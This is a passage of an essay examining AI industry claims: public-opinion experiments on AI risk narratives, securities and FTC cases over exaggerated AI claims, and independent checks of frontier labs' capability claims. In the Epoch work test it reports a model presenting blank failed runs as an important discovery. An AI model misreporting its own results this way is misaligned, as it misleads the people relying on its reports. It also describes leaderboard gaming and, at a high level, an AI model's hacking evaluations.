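In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how warnings about AI affect the public, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

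The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This gives Serazio some support, since the warnings made AI seem more capable of harm. But a reader can think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe without thinking it any better at ordinary work such as accounting. Participants also rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so some may have been rating probability rather than capability.

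Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline after correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

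Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to testing the sales pitch. They gave 97 people excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risk, including a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, and compared their opinions before and after. Afterwards, the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. They were not noticeably more likely to think that AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts. On a combined measure of those beliefs, the results were about seven times more probable if the reading had no effect than if it had one.

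That is a bad outcome for a company trying to sell AI, because readers liked the technology less, trusted its safeguards less, and were no more convinced that it could do the work. The evidence is weak, since the test had fewer than 100 readers and no control group of its own. The combined measure also mixed beliefs about competence with preferences for human workers, and the results on competence alone were inconclusive.

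López de Mántaras argued that describing AI in human terms makes it seem more advanced and so serves as marketing. Hou and colleagues also tested this claim, giving another 718 people descriptions of AI systems with and without such language, and found little or no difference in what participants believed afterward. Repeated exposure over years could still have an effect that a single session would not show.

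Claims that AI will arrive soon do not seem to move people much either. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Shorter timelines made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages for rousing the public against AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

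None of these participants was deciding whether to invest a billion dollars or how to vote on a bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, makes the second point about distraction. Even if individuals can worry about two things at once, a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose which experts to hire and which problem to investigate.

### Which versions survive

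The claim that executives make up catastrophes to attract investors fits the record badly. Many people who would have profited from the fear dismissed it, and Altman omitted such warnings while he was raising billions. A narrower version of the claim may be true of OpenAI's early years, when money was scarce and some donors shared Altman's fears. But he could have sought out those donors because he agreed with them, and it is impossible to tell from his statements alone whether the fears or the search for donors came first.

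Serazio's own version holds up partly because it claims so little. If a warning can be true, sincere and unintentionally good for business, almost nothing an executive says about danger could count against that version. It would still need evidence that warnings raise money. Researchers could look for this by giving professional investors the same prospectus with and without the pages on catastrophe. Even if the version with those pages raised more, the result would show only how investors respond to warnings, and people would still have to judge the danger on other evidence.

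The suspicion about rules is the most useful in practice because anyone can examine the proposals. A lawmaker can ask what a rule would cost each company and who would choose the inspectors without guessing whether Amodei is sincere.

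## Court cases and regulators' actions over false AI claims

Courts and regulators can demand a company's internal messages and compare them with its public statements, so their cases sometimes reveal whether an executive knew a claim was false, which outsiders can usually only guess. American law gives them several grounds for acting, and some kinds of claim are much more open to legal challenge than others.

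### What US law forbids

The main law against securities fraud is Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which the SEC applies through its Rule 10b-5. Investors who sue under this law must show that someone made a false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, that they relied on the statement when they traded, and that it cost them money. They must also show scienter, meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. An executive who sincerely believes an exaggerated claim therefore has a good defense.

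Investors usually have to present evidence of scienter before they can demand the company's documents, so many suits fail early. In September 2026 a New York judge dismissed a suit that accused UiPath, which sells automation software, of falsely promoting the success of a new strategy. The investors had not shown that the defendants inflated the share price on purpose, according to Law360's *Software Co. UiPath Beats Investor Suit Over Sales For Good*.

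Regulators have an easier task. Under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, the SEC can act against anyone who obtains money through an untrue statement while selling securities, even if the person was only careless. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, does not have to prove intent either. It treats a factual claim about a product as deceptive if the company had no reasonable evidence for it when it made the claim, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

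The law is even stricter about an S-1. Section 11 of the 1933 act makes a company liable for a serious misstatement in its registration document even if nobody there knew it was false. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot. Damages are measured from the offering price, which was $83 for each of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering. If Anthropic's S-1 contained such a misstatement, each dollar that the shares fell below $83 could expose it to as much as $980 million in claims. On November 23 the shares were still above $83, so people who had bought at the first day's closing price had lost money but could have recovered none of it under Section 11.

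Buyers must also trace their shares to the misleading document. In March 2026 an appeals court rejected a Section 11 claim against Barclays on this ground, as Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) explains. Tracing is easiest just after a company goes public, when nearly every share on the market comes from the offering. It becomes harder once insiders start selling older shares.

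The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields a forward-looking statement from investors' lawsuits if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also shields a forecast if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Most courts require only one of these two conditions, so meaningful warnings can protect even a forecast that the speaker did not believe.

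The act excludes initial public offerings and covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so OpenAI cannot rely on it while it remains private. It does not restrain the SEC or prosecutors. Judges have developed a similar doctrine that also covers public offerings, which is one reason for a company like Anthropic to fill so much of its S-1 with warnings.

Courts also dismiss complaints about puffery, which is boasting so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Opinions are harder to classify. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about the basis for the opinion. A chief executive who wrote "we believe our model is safe" in an S-1, without mentioning that the company's own testers disagreed, could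 be liable.

Tessera, an imaginary AI system, found 40 of 100 planted flaws, and its safeguards failed in 3 of 60 attempted attacks. Its maker could describe it in safer or riskier ways.

| Could bring a lawsuit | Probably could not | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Tessera found 70 of the 100 flaws in our test." | "Tessera is a revolution in security." | The test results contradict the first sentence. The second is puffery. |
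| "Tessera works without human help," when staff check every report | "We are trying to make Tessera work without human help," when the company really is | One describes a present ability and the other a goal. |
| "Our safeguards keep attackers out." | "Testers beat our safeguards in 3 of 60 attempts, and attackers may do the same." | The second discloses the failures. |
| "Next year's version will protect a whole bank unaided," in an S-1, with no test behind it and no warnings | The same sentence on a listed company's earnings call, labeled as a forecast and with specific warnings | The 1995 act covers the call but not the public offering. |

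*"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) similarly advises companies to separate what they are working on from what their product can do. A company that publishes a success rate takes a greater legal risk than one that calls its product revolutionary. That risk makes exact figures somewhat more credible but gives executives a reason to stay vague.

The law does little to check distant forecasts. Investors must sue within three years of a public offering under Section 11, and within five years of a fraudulent statement under Section 10(b). An investor who hears a forecast in 2026 about AI in 2035 therefore can't wait to see whether it comes true before suing. In the earlier model of a speaker's incentives, *k*, the strength of checking, is close to zero for such forecasts.

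These rules also do little to deter executives from exaggerating danger. Investors who bought shares despite a dire warning have little basis for complaint if the product turns out to be harmless. But they can complain if a company hides a danger, and sometimes if it describes a danger as merely possible after it has already happened.

Cornerstone Research also describes a May 2026 appeals court ruling in a case about the clothing retailer Gap. Gap had warned that it might misjudge demand, and investors said it already had. The court sided with Gap because every clothing shop sometimes orders the wrong clothes, but it distinguished such universal risks from specific events. By that reasoning, an AI company that warned that its agents "could" break into another firm's computers, after one had done so, would be in a weaker position than Gap.

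### AI that turned out to be people

Presto Automation sold fast-food restaurants a system called Presto Voice, which took drive-through orders. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that this was false. In the first version that Presto built itself, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. A better version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person about 70% of the time.

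Presto also reported that its system completed at least 95% of orders without intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff and left out the workers abroad. This resembles the strategic polysemy that LaCroix and colleagues describe, since the company used "non-intervention" in one sense and investors naturally understood it in another. Before September 2022, every Presto unit in commercial use ran on another company's AI, which Presto called "our technology" in some of its filings.

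Several executives knew the wording was a problem. In January 2023 one of them objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". The company explained the workers' role only in late 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating. Until then, an analyst who followed Presto's shares had not realized how many orders people were handling and so, unlike the investors in Stein's model, did not know to discount the company's claims.

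Presto raised about $55.5 million when it went public in September 2022 and another $9.5 million in May 2023. The SEC ordered it to stop violating company reporting rules and the rule that requires proof only of carelessness. After considering Presto's finances and cooperation, the SEC imposed no fine. Presto, whose shares Nasdaq had already delisted, neither admitted nor denied the findings. If regulators are lenient with companies that cannot pay, failing companies may face the smallest penalties for exaggerating, even though they have some of the strongest reasons to do it.

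The allegations against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate, are more serious because he is accused of lying deliberately. Nate promised that users could buy from any shopping site with a single tap, with AI filling in the size, address and payment details. Saniger told investors that the AI needed human help only in unusual cases. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (April 2025) that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center allegedly completed the purchases by hand.

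Prosecutors also say Saniger told employees to keep the automation rate secret, limited access to the dashboard that displayed it and called the data a trade secret. If proven, this would be strong evidence of intent, because someone who believed the product worked would have had much less reason to hide the figure. Nate had hired data scientists to develop AI for the task, so the company may have begun as a sincere project. AI agents in 2026 can do some of this shopping, but that doesn't make the claim true of the app Saniger was selling in 2021.

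Prosecutors say Saniger raised more than $40 million. The SEC puts the figure at more than $42 million in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), which describes its parallel civil case. It wants to recover the gains and ban him from running public companies. Each of the two criminal charges carries up to 20 years in prison. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and received bail on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

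### Claims with no evidence behind them

In 2024, the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their AI. Delphia lacked the predictive AI it advertised. O'Melveny's *SEC Targets "AI Washing" in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* reports that Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021, corrected some of its statements and then made new false ones, which are hard to attribute to optimism. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC fined Delphia $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings. Both firms sold financial advice, so the people they misled were clients and prospective clients.

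DoNotPay, a subscription service, advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to check its legal work. In January 2025, the commissioners unanimously approved a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer unless it had evidence. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The case concerned the company's lack of evidence for its claims and doesn't show how well the chatbot performed.

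Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said in 2025 that testing had found it to be 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance.

The FTC started more than a dozen cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025, by Fleischaker's count. It did so even though the Trump administration told it that July to review its AI investigations and past orders in case they burdened innovation, as Mondaq reports. DLA Piper's total of thirteen since 2024 is hard to reconcile with Fleischaker's count, so the two law firms may be classifying cases differently. Many of the recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, and in some the FTC has also charged suppliers that gave resellers deceptive sales material. By October 2026 it had settled with Evolv, Growth Cave, Air AI, Workado and DoNotPay, according to Everything-PR's *What Is Operation AI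 Comply?*.

False AI claims are sometimes just a new way to sell an old kind of fraud. In August 2026 a jury convicted a businessman over a $24 million Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. He had promised returns of up to 30% a year from an "AI supercomputer" that mined cryptocurrency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crypto bro faces 280 years in prison for defrauding investors*.

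### Apple's Siri promises

Phone buyers and shareholders sued Apple over AI features that it had promised and then delayed. In June 2024 Apple announced that its voice assistant, Siri, would gain new AI features over the next year. The complaint by BLB&G (2025), a law firm for shareholders, quotes Apple's promise that Siri would "take hundreds of new actions in and across Apple and third-party apps". In March 2025 Apple said that the improved Siri would come later.

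The National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog, found that Apple's phrase "available now" implied that the improved Siri would be ready at launch. Apple replied that nearly two dozen AI features were available and that it had always said others would follow, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*. The watchdog's decisions have no legal force, but Fleischaker notes that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers cite them. She says the watchdog repeatedly objects to AI advertising that claims features are available before they are, uses misleading demonstrations, or bases productivity claims only on users' impressions.

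Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay the phone buyers $250 million without admitting wrongdoing (Quartz, 2026). A judge gave preliminary approval on July 17, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026). The Next Web reports that owners will get between $25 and $95 a device and that about 36 million people are eligible. After an estimated $70 million in lawyers' fees, the remaining $180 million would cover $25 payments for 7.2 million devices, so payments can be that large only if most eligible owners don't file claims. The settlement is less than one day's profit for Apple, which earned about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year.

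The shareholders have a harder case because they have to prove what Apple knew. They say that its promises about Siri and its claims to be obeying a court order about app sales kept the share price artificially high. Apple answers that there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, as Firstpost's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026) reports. In February 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the suit, and both sides have finished their written arguments, according to Kessler Topaz, another law firm for shareholders. If Apple's engineers expected to finish on time, the announcement was a wrong forecast and not a fraud, even though customers' phones lacked the advertised features.

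### How many lawsuits, and against whom

Investors filed 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research. All 15 of the 2026 cases alleged fraud under Section 10(b), and one also relied on Section 11. The "AI-related" category is broad. Seven of the 2026 cases were about AI development, but six were about data centers or hardware, where the dispute may have nothing to do with what an AI system can do.

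AI-related suits made up only 13% of the main class actions in the first half of 2026, but the companies involved were very large. According to Cornerstone Research, these suits accounted for $385 billion (73%) of the $529 billion that defendants lost in market value at the end of the periods in dispute. Share prices also fall for other reasons, so this figure does not measure the damage done by false claims.

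Class actions rarely establish who told the truth. Only three reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, and none was about AI. In one, the jury found Elon Musk, who heads a frontier AI lab, liable for misleading investors with statements about the number of fake accounts on Twitter. Those statements disparaged the company rather than promoted it.

Professional skeptics can also be convicted of fraud. In June another jury convicted Andrew Left, a prominent short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), of securities fraud for trading against the positions he recommended in public. That verdict creates no legal risk for a professor who plays AI down without trading any shares.

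The findings against Delphia and Presto's internal messages are good evidence that some companies have overstated their AI while people there knew it. They don't show how common this is, because regulators would bring ten cases whether they caught 1% of 1,000 companies that exaggerated or half of 20. A rise in cases could mean more exaggeration, more enforcement or simply more companies making claims about AI.

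None of the AI washing cases described here was brought against a frontier lab. The labs' private status doesn't explain this, since Nate was also private. One explanation is that customers can test the labs' products, which makes simple lies easier to catch. But investors whose shares have multiplied in value also have no losses to sue over, and investigators can count the workers in a call center much more easily than they can prove that a chief executive didn't believe a forecast about superintelligence. The lack of cases is therefore only slight evidence in the labs' favor. A continued lack of cases will be more informative now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, because a sharp fall in the price could lead to a lawsuit in which lawyers can read what its staff wrote about its models.

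Academics who sell shares in a start-up face the same securities laws as anyone else. For their research, however, universities can dismiss them, funders can withhold grants and journals can retract papers. In 2025, MIT publicly disowned a former student's paper on AI. US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so a professor who only exaggerates a real result in a press release has not committed it, and people who believed the exaggeration usually cannot sue anyone over it.

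## Company claims checked by independent tests

The legal cases don't cover the frontier labs, but outsiders can check some of those labs' claims themselves. Anyone with access to a model can test it, and the correctness of a published mathematical proof doesn't depend on who funded it.

Each claim below gets a verdict of upheld, partly upheld or not upheld. The verdict depends on what an ordinary listener would have taken the claim to mean, so a literally true claim can still fail. The testers also have stakes in the results, since some compete with the company and others rely on it for money or access.

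### Claude Mythos and hacking

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a group of business partners but not to the public, because it thought the model was too good at attacking software. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It added that Mythos had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman concluded that every criminal and terrorist group would be able to hack major infrastructure if such a tool became widely available.

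Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, objected that Anthropic had left out comparisons and the rate of false positives, which are reported flaws that turn out to be harmless or imaginary. If a tool reports 10,000 flaws and 2,000 are real, its maker can truthfully say it found thousands of flaws, but engineers will waste most of their time on the other 8,000. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how many of the same flaws an older tool would have found. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's evidence, though the missing figures don't show that Mythos was weak.

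The figure of "thousands" was also an estimate. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* cites a Tom's Hardware analysis that found Anthropic had extrapolated it from fewer than 200 manually reviewed reports. If reviewers picked 200 reports at random and confirmed 90% of them, the margin of error would be only about four percentage points, but extrapolating would be a serious mistake if they had started with the most promising reports.

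Cal Newport, a Georgetown computer scientist who writes popular books about concentration and technology, thought Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos was overblown. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he points out that Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws. On a well-known security benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%, which he calls "solid incremental progress". The improvement looks larger when measured by failures, which fell by about half, from a third of the tasks to a sixth.

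Newport's other evidence was that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. The security researcher Stanislav Fort tried eight of them on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicized, and all eight found it. But a reader commenting on Newport's article quoted a report by Fort's company, Aisle, in which the researchers said they gave the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. Mythos had to find the flaw in a large body of code where almost everything worked. The reader also noticed that a second experiment Newport cited, from the head of Hugging Face, was the same one. Aisle has its own AI security product, so it stood to gain from showing that Mythos was unnecessary.

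The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, whereas neither Khlaaf nor Newport was reporting tests of it. The institute has no shares to sell, but it relies on labs for access to their models, and there would be less need for it if AI turned out to be harmless.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos completed all the steps in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps per run. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged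 16 steps.

Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial network, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial ones. The institute later reported that Mythos had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs, up from three. That rise is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because with so few runs, chance would produce an increase at least that large between two equally capable models about one time in five.

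These simulations were easier than many real targets because no defenders were watching the network and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company systems once inside the network, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The evidence partly supports Anthropic's claim about skill. The institute confirmed a clear advance and found that Mythos could do work that takes professionals days, but it did not give human experts the same tests, so its results can't show that Mythos surpasses nearly all of them. The claim about thousands of flaws also has some support from the flaws that were reviewed, but most of the total was an extrapolation. Friedman's conclusion went well beyond what the institute found. Newport went too far in the other direction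 when he suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to a handful of benchmarks, because such tuning would not explain its lead on a simulation the institute had built itself.

Newport recommends almost entirely discounting what AI companies say until someone independent has verified it. Anyone who followed that advice in April would have been right to ignore the claimed number of flaws, but would not have expected the large advance in hacking ability.

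### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it accurately reported that an experimental chat version had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it second in the world. LMArena users ask a question and pick the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns their votes into ratings like those used in chess.

Meta did not release the version that scored 1417 on LMArena. It disclosed in small print that this version was optimized for conversation, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. When LMArena rated the version Meta released, it came 32nd. A developer who read the announcement would have expected to download the second-best chat model in the world, so the claim is not upheld.

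Critics also accused Meta of training the model on the questions in other benchmarks, which the company denied. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun, who is also a professor at New York University, had by then left Meta to start his own company. He had reasons to distance himself from Llama 4, but he was also in a good position to know how it had been tested.

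In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues argued that the problem went beyond Meta. They found that LMArena let some companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before Llama 4 came out.

A company can gain from this even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose that luck in the voting moves each version's rating up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest-rated of 27 equal versions will then be rated about 20 points too high on average. Readers are in the same position as the buyer in Milgrom's model, who sees a salesman's best results but doesn't know how many results they were chosen from.

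LMArena replied that the versions differ in quality, so a company that tries several and chooses the one people like best has found a better model. That is a good defense of testing many versions if the company releases the winner, but Meta had released a different one.

Singh and several of her colleagues worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, so they had an interest in showing that the rankings favored larger rivals. Other colleagues were at universities such as Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The team published its figures, and LMArena could contest them in detail. LMArena also had a stake in the dispute. It began as a neutral research project at the University of California, Berkeley, but the month after the dispute it raised $100 million as a company, and its customers included companies whose models it ranked.

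### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The FrontierMath score that Romer wrote about, more than 25% for OpenAI's o3 model, dates from December 2024. Four months later, after o3 went on sale, Epoch ran the test itself and o3 solved about 10% of the problems.

OpenAI's test used 180 problems and Epoch's used 290. OpenAI also let o3 use far more computing power on each problem, and may have given it better supporting software. The o3 that customers could buy was a different model from the one OpenAI tested in December, because the company had since tuned it to be faster and more useful in ordinary products. OpenAI's original chart also showed a second, lower score, which was close to Epoch's result.

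The retest partly supports OpenAI's claim. OpenAI seems to have had a system that could solve a quarter of the problems under generous conditions, but the system available to subscribers in April did not perform as well. Epoch had been criticized for being slow to disclose its funding from OpenAI, yet it published a retest that embarrassed the company. Epoch probably valued its reputation as a tester more than OpenAI's goodwill.

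OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Whatever o3 could do in 2024, nobody can now use its disappointing score to argue that such problems are beyond AI.

### High scores and ordinary work

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent model in the world and a leader in software engineering, science and professional work. Besides the FrontierMath result, the company reported scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking.

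Epoch compares models with an index that combines many benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee ranked Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. These gaps are small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Fable 5.1's overall score had risen to 166 and Astra shared first place with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

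A benchmark score can also be a poor guide to useful work. Of eight benchmarks Epoch had recently examined, it judged one sound and three flawed, and it could not get enough information about the other four. Even sound benchmarks differ from most jobs because their questions usually have answers that a computer can grade.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks based on the work of Epoch's employees, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results against the requirements Epoch sets for people. Astra and Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Both still failed, because an editor would have sent back every piece of their work.

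The failures were often failures of judgment. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's charts and then produced a cluttered one. Astra ran an experiment on other AI models in which it set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important discovery about the models' abilities. (Companies and professors are evidently not the only ones who overstate their results.)

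Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index.

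The finding that no model passed any task is less damning than it sounds. In the October round, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models master, only tasks that models fail will remain. The graders also work at Epoch, and some may not want to find that a machine can do their jobs, although Epoch tracks AI progress and would get plenty of attention for announcing such a result.

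Results of this kind go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes another test, in which agents attempt paid freelance projects with up to 24 hours of computing time for each. The share they completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, though most of the work was still not good enough to hand to a client.

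OpenAI's description of Astra was partly right. The model was among the best in the world and probably the best at mathematics, but a manager who read "professional work" as a promise that it could do an analyst's job would have been wrong. OpenAI had not said that it could, and a word like "leader" is too vague for most courts to treat as a false claim.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand questions, many of them still open. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tracks them on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

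Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had listed those problems as open because he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved them. Weil deleted his post. Demis Hassabis, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the episode embarrassing.

The claim is not upheld. Finding a forgotten paper can save a mathematician months of work, but it is a different ability from solving a problem nobody has solved, and Weil's readers naturally thought he meant the second. The word "open" caused the confusion, though Weil could have avoided it by asking Bloom first. Bloom was close to an ideal checker because he had no product to sell and knew what his own website meant by it. He responded within hours, and people who exaggerate claims like this one are penalized almost immediately, at least by embarrassment.

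### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI made a far bigger claim eleven months later, and this one held up. On September 8, 2026, it announced that an unreleased model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move, can break down. This means that in a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth, some quantity can grow without limit in a finite time. Whether this can happen is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

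*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the proof applies when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, and that the case without such a force is still open. Many newspaper readers will have missed this qualification, but it doesn't disqualify the proof, because a breakdown with a smooth force counts as a solution under Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem.

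The claim is upheld, even though Aaronson doubted a week after the announcement that any human had read and understood the 166-page written proof. An OpenAI model had also written the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step, so confirming that the proof is correct doesn't require a person to read all of it. The check doesn't depend on how clever the argument sounds or who wrote it. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the one they care about, but that is a much shorter job than reading the proof.

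A dispute over credit followed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, and they had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned of their approach and then used its far greater resources to get ahead of them. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI started work on September 1, after hearing rumors about solved prize problems, and put about 10,000 agents on the task. OpenAI says it did not look at the two researchers' data. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely.

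Both sides agree that the approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher objects that OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its proof, so readers cannot tell which ideas came from the earlier work, from OpenAI's staff or from the model.

If Buckmaster is right about everything, OpenAI behaved badly and its model deserves less credit for originality, but the equations would still break down. Originality is part of the capability claim, because extending somebody else's promising approach demonstrates less ability than inventing it. But extending it far enough to settle a prize problem within a week or so is still extraordinary, and OpenAI's only advantages were more computing power and, possibly, a hint about where to look.

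### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean. People must check the other 400 or so. After one day, three papers had been withdrawn, or 0.4% of the total, but that count is a minimum because people will need far longer to go through the rest. The claim holds for the checked papers and, apart from the three withdrawn, has held so far for the others.

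OpenAI also disclosed how often the model had failed, which companies rarely do. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model worked from a list of about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and solved or advanced about 9% of them. A company that wanted only to impress could have published the 372 successes without mentioning the list.

Many mathematicians disliked the release anyway. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It objected that OpenAI had ignored a group of mathematicians who had asked companies not to try advanced problems on their internal models, and it denied that the release advanced mathematics. Its statement does not identify an error in any of the manuscripts.

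In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of their field. They argue that mathematics exists to increase human understanding as well as to solve problems, and that a flood of machine-made proofs could endanger that understanding (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Terence Tao signed it, although he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

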